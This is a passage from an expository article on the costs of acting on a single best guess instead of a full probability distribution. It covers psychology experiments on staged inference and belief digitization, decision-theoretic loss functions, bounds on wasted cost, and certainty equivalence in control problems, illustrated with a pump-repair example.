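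Argmax also treats a tiny lead like a large one. In another set of category-learning problems, the second most probable cluster sometimes had 99.97% of the probability of the first, so the cluster the algorithm chose could depend on how many digits the computer stored. When Sanborn and colleagues reran an earlier study's best-fitting version of the algorithm, its error rose from 0.18 to 0.32 and the problems' order of difficulty changed.

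The local MAP algorithm isn't always worse than sampling. For one classic experiment, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings, compared with 0.90 for one sample and 0.93 for 100. A single sample also leaves out the runner-up and the margin, just as a single best guess does. The advantage of sampling is that its mistakes vary, so single samples averaged over many runs or many people come close to the posterior. The local MAP algorithm makes the same mistake each time it is given the objects in the same order.

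A program can also recover from a bad commitment if it keeps the evidence. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a system that holds a small pool of hypotheses written in words and code. After each observation, a language model proposes new hypotheses based on the current pool and everything observed so far. A hypothesis that the system dropped early can therefore return, which is impossible in Anderson's algorithm.

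Language models may commit early to an answer when they write out their reasoning first. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes an idealised account in which the model starts from one hypothesis and every later step depends on it, so text contradicting the hypothesis becomes improbable. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracked which answer models favoured before they stated one. Some settled early on a wrong answer and kept it, but in other cases a clear early favourite later lost its lead.

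### Do people update from a label?

Choosing a category partway through a task changes how people use later evidence. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people a sequence of twelve discs and asked them to estimate the average position that the discs came from. After the sixth disc, people judged whether this position was left or right of a line. When the average position was close to the line, the discs that followed influenced the final estimate more if they agreed with that judgement than if they contradicted it. The effect was weaker when people received a left or right cue instead of making the judgement themselves.

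Brain recordings showed that the parietal cortex, which helps to process where things are, still encoded the contradictory discs precisely, but people made less use of them. The commitment changed the weight of the observation itself. Restoring a label to a fixed confidence is a different fault, because it still gives each new observation its correct likelihood ratio.

Lee, Lim and Lee (2025), in *Belief updating in decision-variable space*, found that a label affects the next judgment more strongly when it is more precise. In the first of seven experiments, 58 people sorted rings by size into two, four or eight classes. Their answers were drawn towards the class they had chosen for the previous ring, and more strongly when there were more classes. Lee, Lim and Lee propose that choosing "small" out of two classes limits a person's belief to the lower half of the range, while choosing the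 smallest of eight limits it to the lowest eighth. That belief then becomes the prior for the next ring. In effect, people treat the label as certainly correct but remain unsure where in its range the size fell. Doing this could help when successive things tend to be alike, but the sizes in this experiment were random.

A label can also affect which evidence people look for. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates anchoring, which gives too much weight to an initial cue, from confirmation bias, in which a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis seeks out tests and symptoms that support it. An engineer who reads "seal" may never look for a vibration recording, so the recording would be missing from any later update, whatever the method.

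Dewitt, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty*, studied how people learn from a case whose outcome they don't know. They told 225 people about two early-warning tests for cancer. The blood test's positive results had been right 6 times out of 7, and the scan's negative results 4 times out of 7. (Half of the design swapped the two tests to control for existing opinions about them.) Then a new patient, with a 50% prior chance of cancer, got a positive blood test and a negative scan. The question is whether people should now trust each test more or less.

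The researchers' Bayesian model gives the blood test a probability of only about 0.61 of being the correct one. In a simplified tally, adding 0.61 of a success to the blood test's record changes it from 6 out of 7 (86%) to 6.61 out of 8 (83%). Adding the other 0.39 to the scan's record changes it from 4 out of 7 (57%) to 4.39 out of 8 (55%). Both tests should look slightly less accurate than before, because each test's probability of being right about this patient is lower than its past success rate.

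Only 6 of the 225 people lowered their accuracy estimates for both tests. A third (75 people) raised their estimate for the better test and lowered it for the other, which would be correct if they knew that the better test was right. Another 73 changed neither estimate. These last two groups were about equally sure that the better test was right, at 76% and 75% on average. But those who had raised their estimate for it would need to be 76% sure before doing so, while those who had changed nothing would need to be 84% sure. Dewitt and colleagues conclude that both groups saw only two options, treating the better test as right or ignoring the case.

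This fits what people reported. Of those who raised their estimate for the better test, 81% said they had assumed it was right this time. Of those who changed nothing, 60% said it would be wrong to change anything before knowing whether the patient really had cancer. But 14 of the 73 said one more case would make only a negligible difference, which is reasonable when the changes are two or three percentage points. The study recorded only the direction of each change, so it can't show how far people were from the right amount.

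The effects could grow if people repeatedly assumed that the better test was right. After five more patients with the same conflicting results, the blood test's tally would be 11 out of 12 and the scan's 4 out of 12. The gap between them would have doubled, from 29 to 58 percentage points, before anyone found out whether any of those patients had cancer. Dewitt and colleagues didn't test this, and they suggest that people might compensate by occasionally assuming that the scan was right instead.

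## What goes wrong when a stored best guess is used to answer another question, and do people reason this way?

The plant manager wants to know how long the first pump will be out of action. That depends on which part failed, since replacing a seal takes 2 hours, replacing a bearing takes 10 and freeing a valve takes 4. Using the answer to one uncertain question to answer another is what psychologists call staged, or multistage, inference.

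The law of total probability is the rule for combining the stages. If exactly one of the hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on is true, the probability of any other claim Z is

P(Z) = P(Z | H₁) P(H₁) + P(Z | H₂) P(H₂) + …

The same weighting works for averages. With probabilities of 0.5 for the seal, 0.3 for the bearing and 0.2 for the valve, the expected downtime is

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 hours

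A manager who has only the entry "seal", and treats it as certain, expects a stoppage of 2 hours and sees no risk of one longer than 8 hours, when that risk is 0.3.

Two hours is the most probable repair time, but it is a bad figure for planning. If 100 pumps had this same posterior, a plan based on the best guess would allow 200 hours for repairs that would take about 480. The errors don't average out, because a bearing and a valve both take longer to fix than a seal.

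The error is the sum, over the other hypotheses, of each one's probability times the difference it would make to the answer. For the first pump this is 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 hours. For the second pump, where the bearing and the valve each have a probability of only 0.01, it is 0.1 hours, or six minutes. The error is also small when the other hypotheses would give nearly the same answer, and it can be zero when their differences cancel. If a bearing took 3 hours and a valve half an hour, the expected downtime for the first pump would be exactly 2 hours.

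### How errors build up over several steps

Suppose a record has ten fields, each filled with its most probable value, which has a 0.9 probability of being right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Someone who looks up one field will be right nine times in ten, but someone who orders a replacement pump that has to match all ten will get the wrong pump about two times in three. For a 90% chance that the whole record is right, each field would need a probability of about 0.99.

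These figures change if the errors are related. If a single misreading causes all of them, the whole record is right 90% of the time. If no two errors occur together, every record has exactly one wrong field.

A chain of reasoning has the same problem. If each of ten steps has a 0.9 chance of being right when the earlier steps are right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.35. A reasoner who treats every earlier answer as certain will give the last one a probability of 0.9. The last answer can still be right even if some earlier steps are wrong. If ten people in turn pass on a "yes" or a "no", and each has a 0.1 chance of reversing it, the final message matches the original with probability ½(1 + 0.8¹⁰), or about 0.55, because an even number of reversals cancels out.

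Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, worked out the mathematics of such chains for the US Army. An analyst might use a message to judge how the enemy has placed its forces, use that to judge which warning signs are present, and use those to judge whether the enemy will attack, defend or withdraw. If H is the enemy's plan, A the warning signs, B the placing of the forces and D the message, then

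P(D | H) = Σⱼ Σₖ P(Aⱼ | H) P(Bₖ | Aⱼ) P(D | Bₖ)

The formula assumes that each stage depends only on its neighbours. It implies that a weak link anywhere in the chain limits how much the message can reveal about the plan, however strong the other links are.

### Early experiments with unreliable reports

A person using the best-guess strategy treats the most probable answer to one question as certain when answering the next. In 1972, James Steiger and Charles Gettys wrote about the errors this causes. In *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (1973), Gettys, Kelly and Peterson considered the hypothesis that people reason this way.

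Edgar Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, compared several strategies using the answers of 21 soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters. Each soldier answered 60 problems about two urns with different mixtures of red and blue balls. An agent of known reliability reported a sample from one urn, and the soldier said which urn it probably came from and gave the odds.

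A version with a single ball shows how the stages combine. One urn is 95% blue and the other is 5% blue, so a blue ball favours the first urn by 19 to 1. Now suppose that nobody sees the ball except an agent who reports its colour correctly 70% of the time. The probability of the report "blue" is

- 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68 if the ball came from the first urn
- 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32 if it came from the second.

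The report therefore favours the first urn by only about 2.1 to 1. Someone who takes the report as true will put the ratio at 19 to 1. Even if one urn held only blue balls and the other only red, this agent's report could not favour either urn by more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

Of the 21 soldiers, 20 said they had worked out the odds as if the report were true and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. In the single-ball version, this gives 19 × 0.7 = 13.3. On average, the soldiers' odds correlated 0.31 with the correct odds and 0.65 with a simple multiplying rule. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the rule multiplied the odds each soldier had given for a perfectly reliable agent. This last rule has an unfair advantage because it predicts a soldier's answers from that soldier's other answers, but the soldiers' descriptions of their method also support it.

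Edgar Johnson concludes that multiplying is not a best-guess strategy, because the soldiers did lower their odds when the agent was less reliable. But it shares that strategy's main fault, because it ignores that a false report of "blue" means the ball was red, which is evidence for the other urn. When an agent is right only half the time, the report is worthless, yet the rule still gives odds of 9.5 to 1. The soldiers' actual odds were usually too close to even, which offset part of this error, and became too extreme only with the least reliable agents.

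Johnson and Halpin also describe an experiment in which 18 soldiers judged what type of division they were facing. The clue concerned the division itself, one of its battalions or one of its companies. The more stages between the clue and the division, the more extreme the soldiers' estimates were compared with the correct ones. The best-guess strategy would produce this pattern, but so would any method that carries forward too little of the uncertainty, including the multiplying rule.

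### Predicting from an uncertain category

Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross began a longer line of research in 1994, using drawings supposedly made by different children. One set had five triangles, three of them by a child named Bob. People who heard about a new triangle said that Bob had probably drawn it, with about 60% confidence. They then predicted its colour from the colours in Bob's drawings alone. Changing the drawings by the less probable children did not change their predictions.

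An experiment can also fail to find a difference because it is too noisy. In *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, Murphy and Ross therefore introduced a method that can classify each answer as based on one category or on several. Murphy, Chen and Ross give an example in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*. Federico has drawn seven squares, four striped and three black. Cyrus has drawn four squares, enough of them black that black is the most common pattern overall. A new square turns up. Federico probably drew it, so someone who considers only him will predict stripes, while someone who considers both children will predict black.

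In an experiment of this kind with 47 people, only 30% of the answers took both children into account. Twenty-two people consistently used one child, and seven consistently used both. They gave the most probable child a probability of around 65%, so they knew that they might have the wrong one.

When Murphy and Ross asked for the probability that each of the four children had drawn the square, instead of asking for the most probable child and that child's probability, the share of answers using both children rose to 87%. Murphy and colleagues repeated the comparison with 48 people randomly assigned to the two forms, and the share was 34% with the shorter form and 69% with the longer one. Both groups gave the most probable child almost the same probability (70% and 68%), so the longer form made people more likely to use the other child but hardly changed what they believed about the most probable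 one.

Even the 34% may overstate how many people reasoned correctly, because someone can answer "black" by counting the black squares on the page without thinking about who drew them, and some people will guess it. But about a quarter of the students in the five experiments consistently gave the correct kind of answer, so focusing on one category is common but not universal.

People show the same habit with stories as with drawings. In *Category-based predictions*, Ross and Murphy gave people stories in which an object could belong to either of two categories. People based their predictions on one category even when the story emphasised the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues report that subtler reminders of the second category did lead people to use it.

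### Predicting from an uncertain cause

Categories might be a special case, since an animal is either a rabbit or a skunk, not a mixture of the two. Samuel Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) tested other kinds of hypotheses in eight studies, reported in *Belief digitization*. People learned about two hypotheses that both fitted some information, one more plausible than the other. They acknowledged that the less plausible hypothesis might be true, but ignored it when they used the hypotheses to predict something else. The researchers call this rounding of a probability to 0 or 1 "digitization".

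Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, describe four experiments in detail, each with about 120 people recruited online. In one story, a lake has lost both its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails alone would explain both losses, and so would scuta snails (for the fish) together with aspera snails (for the crayfish). Most people preferred the explanation with one species. Participants also read, for each explanation, whether bacteria "usually" or "occasionally" spread when it is true, and they estimated the probability that bacteria would spread in this lake.

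The table gives the average estimates in per cent. The second and fourth experiments used the same two snail explanations or a similar pair, but differed in how much people knew about the probabilities.

| What people knew | Bacteria occasional either way | Usual only with the more probable cause | Usual only with the less probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the causes; chose one | 51 | 72 | 49 |
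| The same, but rated both causes (66% and 34% on average) | 60 | 71 | 59 |
| Stated probabilities of about 65% and 35% | 66 | 71 | 61 |
| Stated probabilities, with "occasionally" given as 20% and "usually" as 80% | 34 | 65 | 48 |

If people had weighed both causes, the last column would exceed the first by about half as much as the middle column does. In the top three rows, it is no higher than the first. People who had just given the two-species explanation a one-in-three chance made predictions as if it were impossible. The averages exclude people who didn't consistently favour the same explanation (34 of 112 in the first experiment), but including them gave similar results.

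The wording of the stories weakens some of this evidence. With the stated probabilities in the third row, changing "occasionally" to "usually" for the more probable cause raised the estimates by only 5 points. The same change for the less probable cause should then have raised them by about 3 points, which is hard to detect. The estimates instead fell by 5 points, which neither careful weighting nor ignoring the less probable cause would produce.

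Johnson and colleagues therefore also compared each person's answers with the change that the person's own probabilities called for. For the third row, the data were 786 times as probable on the assumption that people fell short of that change as on the assumption that they didn't. For the second row, they were only 1.4 times as probable, which is almost no evidence either way.

Samuel Johnson reports two more versions in *Cognition as Sense-Making* (2017). In one, people learned how often each cause was responsible for such losses. In the other, one cause was more attractive because it predicted nothing that people couldn't check. People again used only the cause they favoured.

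The bottom row of the table is different, because people who had every number on the page did take the less probable cause into account. The correct answers are 20%, 59% and 41%, so the more probable cause should have added 39 points and the less probable cause 21. They added 30 and 14. People responded too weakly to both causes, but the ratio between the two effects was not far off.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that people treated this version as a maths problem instead of relying on intuition. Samuel Johnson also points out that the figures of 20% and 80% made the gap between "occasionally" and "usually" larger as well as more precise, and that the size of the gap may have been what mattered.

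### Predicting asset prices

People might be more careful when they make forecasts about money. Johnson and Hill (2017), in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, asked 400 people about events such as a foreign government's budget. In that example, government spending would probably rise but might fall, and each outcome made an increase in American share prices either likely or unlikely.

On average, people gave an increase a probability of 29% when it was unlikely either way, 73% when it was likely only if spending rose, and 30% when it was likely only if spending fell. They had given a fall in spending a chance of about 17%, and by their own numbers the 30% should have been about 38%. A version about individual companies had almost the same averages, but the shortfall was not statistically significant.

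Another version stated that spending had a 70% chance of rising and a 30% chance of falling, and asked people to predict the value of a share index in three months. They predicted a rise of 0.33% when the index was unlikely to rise whether spending rose or fell, and 0.37% when it was likely to rise only if spending fell. The second figure should have been about 1.75%. Combining all the versions, Johnson and Hill found that people with more investing experience or knowledge were no better at using the less probable outcome. The participants were ordinary people online who rated their own experience and knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about professional traders.

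People may also have understood the question about the index differently. If they thought it asked for the single most probable value, a forecast that ignores the 30% outcome is reasonable, like the 2-hour repair. Johnson and Hill reply that everyone would have to have read it that way, because correct forecasts from even half the group should have raised the average. But they would have raised it by only about 0.7 percentage points, and the comparison has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the data can't rule out that half the group answered correctly. The objection about how people read the question doesn't apply to the versions that asked for the probability of an increase, but the evidence from those versions is more modest.

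If investors reason this way, their valuations will jump too far when the most probable outcome changes. Suppose an index will be worth 110 if the government spends more and 90 if it spends less. When the probability of more spending falls from 70% to 30%, the expected value drops from 104 to 96. An investor who considers only the most probable outcome will lower their valuation from 110 to 90. Johnson and Hill suggest that this could help explain why share prices move more than the underlying businesses seem to justify. They acknowledge that a few traders who understood the mistake could profit from it and so correct the price, a possibility that an experiment on individuals can't test.

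### Estimating after a choice

In perception studies, people can make a staged inference without words or stated probabilities. A participant watches a field of moving dots, says whether the dots are drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line, and then estimates their exact direction. The estimates tend to be too far from the line, on the side the participant chose.

Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli proposed in 2007 that people treat their own choice as certainly correct and base the estimate on what remains of the posterior. Suppose the posterior is a Gaussian centred 1 degree clockwise of the line, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The probability of clockwise is then only 0.63. Someone who takes "clockwise" as certain drops everything on the other side of the line, which moves the mean from 1 degree to 2.8 degrees. If the posterior were centred 10 degrees from the line,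 almost nothing would be on the other side and the estimate would hardly move. If the proposal is right, the bias should be large near the line and disappear further away.

Long Luu and Stocker found this kind of bias again in 2018, when people judged the tilt of groups of lines. They argue that people keep their estimates consistent with their earlier choices. Mehrdad Jazayeri and Anthony Movshon, who reported the bias with moving dots, explained it differently. Brain cells tuned to directions some way from a line are helpful for deciding which side of it something is on, and people may keep giving those cells extra weight when they make the estimate. If so, the bias can arise without people treating the choice as certain. In Park and colleagues' disc experiment, a choice also changed how people weighed the evidence.

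### Why do people leave out the less probable hypothesis?

Unlike the maintenance log, which no longer has the probabilities, people in these experiments often failed to use a probability they still had. Many ignored a figure such as "34%" moments after writing it down, though they used it when the other numbers were there too. Dewitt and colleagues' study of the two cancer tests found a similar all-or-nothing pattern.

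Recent work also suggests that people don't think of all their beliefs as simply true or false. In *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo asked 279 students to classify 20 of their own beliefs about politics, religion, morality and science. The students could say that they believed something was true, or that they believed it was true with some probability. They chose the second answer for 8.7 of the 20 beliefs on average, more often for science than for the other subjects and less often for beliefs they were nearly sure of. But this doesn't show that they would use the probability when they reason, because someone can believe a claim with a probability of 70% and still make the next prediction as if it were certain.

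Samuel Johnson attributes the habit to the effort it saves. In his example, the central bank may or may not raise interest rates, Congress then decides whether to stimulate the economy, a bank changes its reserves in response, and regulators react to the bank. The number of possible sequences multiplies at every step, reaching 59,049 after ten steps with three options each, so people follow one plausible story instead of tracking them all.

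This overstates the difficulty for many problems. If each step depends only on the one before, as in Johnson and Halpin's formula, nobody has to list the sequences. It is enough to carry three probabilities forward from step to step, which takes 81 multiplications in all. The number of sequences matters when later steps depend on the whole history. And the lake problem needs only two multiplications and an addition, so effort can explain the mistake there only if people bring to easy problems a habit that helps with hard ones. (The philosopher Julia Staffel defends reasoning of this simplified kind as often sensible.)

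People may be limited by how many situations they can imagine at once rather than by arithmetic. Johnson and colleagues favour this explanation in the 2020 paper, and it fits the psychologist Jonathan Evans's more general proposal that people consider one possibility at a time unless something prompts them to go further. Murphy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the drawings. They think the longer form worked by putting the second child into working memory, not by teaching people the principle of weighing both.

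But the same prompt doesn't always work. Writing down a probability for every child doubled the share of answers that used both children, but doing so for both explanations didn't change the predictions about the lake. One difference is that people could see the children's drawings and count the squares, while the lake problem used the words "usually" and "occasionally", which gave them no numbers to calculate with. The stakes may also matter, since Johnson and Hill cite a finding that people are more likely to consider several categories when some are dangerous. The evidence best fits a limit on attention that people can overcome when the second possibility is easy to see and the numbers are easy to combine. It doesn't support the stronger claim that people can't reason with degrees of belief.

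A computer can also do the combining. Johnson and Halpin had intelligence officers read 50 messages about an opposing force and judge how strongly each one indicated a particular placement of that force, while a program worked through the remaining stages. These officers tended to identify the enemy's actual plan earlier than officers who worked without the program, and to give it a higher probability. The comparison may overstate the program's benefit, because the researchers had supplied the probabilities linking the later stages.

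## When is a point estimate enough for a decision known in advance?

A manager who asks how long a repair will take usually has a decision to make, such as how many workshop hours to reserve. A technician who knew that decision and how bad each possible mistake would be could use the full posterior to find the Bayes act, the action with the lowest expected loss, and report only that. Often, though, one person has the evidence and another chooses the action. The first passes on a point estimate, and the second makes the plug-in decision, the action that would be best if the estimate were true. For some loss functions and posteriors, the plug-in decision is as good as the Bayes act.

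### Which number to report

The first pump's repair takes 2 hours with probability 0.5, 4 hours with probability 0.2 and 10 hours with probability 0.3. The best number of hours to report depends on the loss function.

Under 0-1 loss, where all mistakes are equally bad, the best report is the most probable value, or mode, which is 2 hours.

Under squared error, the expected loss of reporting a when the truth is θ splits into two parts:

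E[(a − θ)²] = (a − μ)² + Var(θ)

where μ is the posterior mean. The variance is the same whatever the technician reports, so the best report is μ, or 4.8 hours. Its expected loss is 12.16. Reporting the mode adds (2 − 4.8)² = 7.84 to that.

Under absolute error, a small increase in the report adds to the error if the truth is lower and reduces it by the same amount if the truth is higher. Raising the report therefore reduces the expected error until the truth is as likely to be below it as above it, so the technician should report the median.

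If an hour too few costs more than an hour too many, the report should be higher. Let each missing hour cost u and each unused hour cost o. Raising the report pays as long as o × P(θ ≤ a) is less than u × P(θ > a), so the best report is the point where

P(θ ≤ a) = u / (u + o)

If a missing hour costs 4 and an unused hour costs 1, the manager needs the 0.8 quantile, which is the smallest number of hours that will be enough with a probability of at least 0.8. Four hours are enough with a probability of only 0.7, so the manager should reserve 10.

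| Loss function | Best number to report | For the first pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | Mode | 2 hours |
| Absolute error | Median | Anything from 2 to 4 hours |
| Squared error | Mean | 4.8 hours |
| 4 per missing hour, 1 per unused hour | 0.8 quantile | 10 hours |

The mean is also the best report under many other loss functions. Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that, under weak conditions, the loss functions with this property are exactly the Bregman distances between the report and the truth. Each quantile is also the best report under its own family of loss functions.

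The mode has almost no such family. For a list of possible causes, Gneiting's *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (2017) shows that, under standard assumptions, it is always the best answer only with 0-1 loss. The argument for three causes is short if right answers cost nothing. When the seal and the bearing each have a probability of 0.5, the answers "seal" and "bearing" must tie, so mistaking a seal for a bearing must cost the same as the reverse. The same is true of the other two pairs. When each cause has a probability of one third, all three answers must tie, which means that

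SB + SV = SB + BV = SV + BV

where SB is the cost of confusing the seal with the bearing, and so on. These sums are equal only if all three costs are equal.

A forecaster who doesn't know the loss function can score worse than someone who knows nothing. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value. One forecaster knew the process and reported the true mean each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist did best when the error was divided by the forecast. If the informed forecaster had known that absolute error would be used, they could have reported the median and lowered their absolute error to 0.86.

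Gneiting also cites economists who note that people asked for their "best prediction" may report a mean, a median or a mode, because nobody has told them what "best" means. A reader who is given "2 hours" needs to know which of these it is. One remedy is to publish several labelled numbers. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler mention that the Bank of England's Inflation Report gives the mean, median and mode.

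### Acting on "seal" when mistakes have unequal costs

Choosing a repair differs from reporting a number because the possible actions need not match the possible causes. Suppose the plant works out the total cost of each repair, in hundreds of dollars (the figures are again invented). Replacing the seal when the bearing is worn is by far the most expensive mistake, because the bearing then seizes and wrecks the pump.

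| Action | Seal leaking | Bearing worn | Valve stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the seal | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Replace the bearing | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Overhaul the pump | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A mechanic who reads "seal" and treats it as certain will replace the seal, the cheapest action in the first column. With the first pump's posterior of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the expected costs are:

- replace the seal: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 36.5
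- replace the bearing: 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 25 = 19.5
- overhaul the pump: 25

The Bayes act is to replace the bearing, although the seal is the most probable cause. Replacing the seal instead costs 17 more on average. For the second pump, with a posterior of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), replacing the seal costs 6.1 on average and replacing the bearing costs 20, so the same entry, "seal", leads to the right repair.

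Suppose the seal is at fault with probability p, and the bearing and the valve share the remaining probability in the ratio 3 to 2, as they do for the first pump. Replacing the seal then costs 68 − 63p on average, and replacing the bearing costs 19 + p. These are equal at p = 49/64, or about 0.77, so the point estimate "seal" is a safe guide only when p is at least that high. The overhaul doesn't affect this threshold, because it never costs less than replacing the bearing.

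That threshold depends on how the bearing and the valve share the remaining probability. If all of it is on the bearing, the seal needs a probability of at least 0.85. If all of it is on the valve, replacing the seal is the best action at any probability. In general, it is best when

P(bearing) ≤ 0.15 − 0.1 × P(valve)

For this decision, the mechanic mainly needs to know whether the probability that the bearing is the cause is below about 0.15. A log that recorded only this would be more useful here than one that recorded the most probable cause.

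A plug-in decision also never selects an action that is a good compromise but isn't the best under any single hypothesis. Suppose a contractor offers a repair that costs 16 if the seal or the bearing is at fault and 21 if the valve is. Each fault has a cheaper option, at 5, 15 or 20, so a mechanic relying on the log would never choose the contractor, whichever single cause is written there. But with the first pump's posterior, the contractor's repair has an expected cost of 17, which is lower than any other option's.

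### How much can a plug-in decision waste?

A general bound applies to any table of losses. Let m be the MAP value, with a posterior probability of 1 − e, so that e is the probability that it is wrong. Let B be the difference between the largest and smallest losses in the table. For each possible truth h, let D(h) be the loss of the plug-in decision minus the loss of the Bayes act. The expected waste is

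(1 − e) D(m) + Σ P(h) D(h)

where the sum runs over the values other than m. The plug-in decision is the best action when m is true, so D(m) is zero or negative. Every other D(h) is at most B, and the other probabilities add up to e. The expected waste is therefore at most eB.

For the second pump, e is 0.02 and B is 95, so acting on "seal" can waste at most 1.9, and it actually wastes nothing. For the first pump, the bound is 47.5, well above the actual waste of 17, because the bound counts every mistake at the largest possible loss and leaves out the benefit of acting on "seal" when "seal" is right.

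A small e doesn't help if B is huge. In Bishop's X-ray example, "healthy" has a probability of 0.99, but missing a cancer has a loss of 1,000. The bound is therefore 10, and acting on "healthy" wastes 9.01. To guarantee a waste of at most 1, the doctor would need e to be 0.001 or less. If the possible loss has no upper limit, only certainty can guarantee a limit on the waste.

The bound also requires some knowledge of e, which a log containing only the word "seal" doesn't provide. A plant could fix this by having technicians name a cause only when its probability is at least 0.98 and write "unknown" otherwise.

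For a continuous variable, any exact value has a probability of zero, so e is 1 and the bound is useless. What matters is how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. Suppose that moving the truth by one unit changes the loss of any action by at most K. If the estimate is off by a distance d, the plug-in decision can look better than it is by at most Kd, and the Bayes act can look worse than it is by at most Kd. The expected waste is therefore at most

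2K × E[d]

If an operator's estimate of a tank's level is within 2 cm on average, and losses change by at most 3 per centimetre, treating the estimate as exact adds at most 12 to the expected loss.

Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, extend this argument to a series of decisions about a changing system. Their controller estimates the state at each step, by the mean, the MAP value or any other method, and acts as if the estimate had no error. The bound on its sub-optimality is twice a sum over the remaining steps. Each step adds the estimation error's effect on the current cost, plus the error's effect on the next state multiplied by how steeply later costs depend on that state. The bound is useful because finding the best policy from the full posterior is intractable for many large problems. But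 it uses the expected error after the worst possible series of observations, so one rare series that leaves the state very uncertain can make it too loose to help.

### Certainty equivalence

In one class of problems, a plug-in decision is as good as one that uses the full posterior, even when the uncertainty is large. In the 1950s, the economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil studied planners who have to act repeatedly without knowing the future, such as a factory manager who sets production before knowing demand. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) showed that, under certain conditions, the best first action is the same as if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. This property is called certainty equivalence.

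Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, explain that a planner can solve the problem in two steps if the loss in each period is quadratic in the state and the action, and the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. The planner first finds the best action as if the whole future were known, then replaces each unknown future value with its posterior mean.

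A single period shows why the variance drops out. Let x be the current state, with posterior mean m and variance v. The controller chooses an action u, and the next state is y = gx + u plus noise with mean 0 and variance s². If the loss is ru² + y², the expected loss is

ru² + (gm + u)² + g²v + s²

The last two terms raise the expected loss, but they don't contain u, so no action can change them. The best action is u = −gm / (1 + r), which depends on the posterior only through its mean. The lowest expected loss is again a quadratic function of m plus a constant, so the same calculation works for each earlier period. Repeating it also assumes that the controller's actions don't affect how much it will learn, which is true of linear systems with Gaussian noise.

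QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online lecture, has a numerical example with g = 0.9, r = 1 and future losses discounted by 5% per period. The best action is about −0.52 times the current state, whether the noise has a standard deviation of 0 or 3. But the noise raises the expected total loss by about 28 times its variance, or about 250 at a standard deviation of 3. The planner would therefore benefit a lot from reducing the uncertainty, but has no reason to act differently because of it.

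The planner needs the posterior mean. The most probable value can replace it when the noise is Gaussian, because the mean and the mode are then the same, but not for the first pump's repair time, where the mode is far below the mean.

Even "replace every uncertain quantity with its mean" is ambiguous, because the result depends on the scale used for averaging, as it did for the failure probability. If b is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the square of its mean is 4 but the mean of b² is 5. *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* (van de Water and Willems, 1981) avoids this problem with a different definition, which takes the best action for each possible value of the unknowns and averages those actions over the posterior. Under quadratic loss and linear dynamics, the best action is a linear function of the unknowns, so averaging the actions gives the same result as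 inserting the means. The definition can't be applied to the pump, because "replace the seal" and "replace the bearing" have no average.

### How certainty equivalence fails

With an asymmetric loss, the best action depends on the posterior's spread as well as its mean. Suppose the posterior for a repair time is Gaussian with a mean of 5 hours and a standard deviation of 2, and the loss from a missing hour is again four times the loss from an unused one. The manager should reserve the 0.8 quantile, about 6.7 hours. If the standard deviation were 4 and the mean were the same, the manager should reserve about 8.4 hours.

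Limits on the possible actions can also break certainty equivalence. The course notes *Quadratic Criterion / Linear Dynamics* describe a production-planning model that Simon developed with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth. The model's best rule is linear, but it can produce negative values, such as negative production. For a single decision under squared error, the mean is still enough when there is a limit, because the best choice is the allowed value nearest to it. With several decisions, a limit on a later action changes the best earlier action.

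For example, an operator fills a tank in two steps. The first delivery misses the level that the operator aims for by 1 cm, with equal chances of being too high or too low. The loss is the square of the final distance from the target plus the square of any correction made in the second step. If the operator could add or remove water in that step, the best plan would be to aim straight at the target. Now suppose the operator can only add water. The best response to a shortfall of d is to add half of it, at a loss of d²/2, but an excess of d can't be corrected and costs d². Aiming z below the target has an expected loss of

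½(1 − z)² + ¼(1 + z)²

which is lowest at z = 1/3. If the delivery missed by 3 cm instead of 1, the operator should aim a full centimetre low. The mean error is zero in both cases, so someone who replaced the error with its mean would always aim at the target.

Aversion to risk has a similar effect. Someone who especially wants to avoid large losses can minimise the expected exponential of the loss instead of the expected loss. Take the earlier one-period problem with g = 1, no noise and a Gaussian posterior for x. If λ measures the aversion to risk, minimising the expected value of exp(λ × loss / 2) gives

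u = −m / (1 + r(1 − λv))

provided that λv is below 1. The variance v now affects the action. With r = 1, the best action is −0.5m when λv is 0 and about −0.67m when λv is 0.5, so greater uncertainty calls for a stronger correction.

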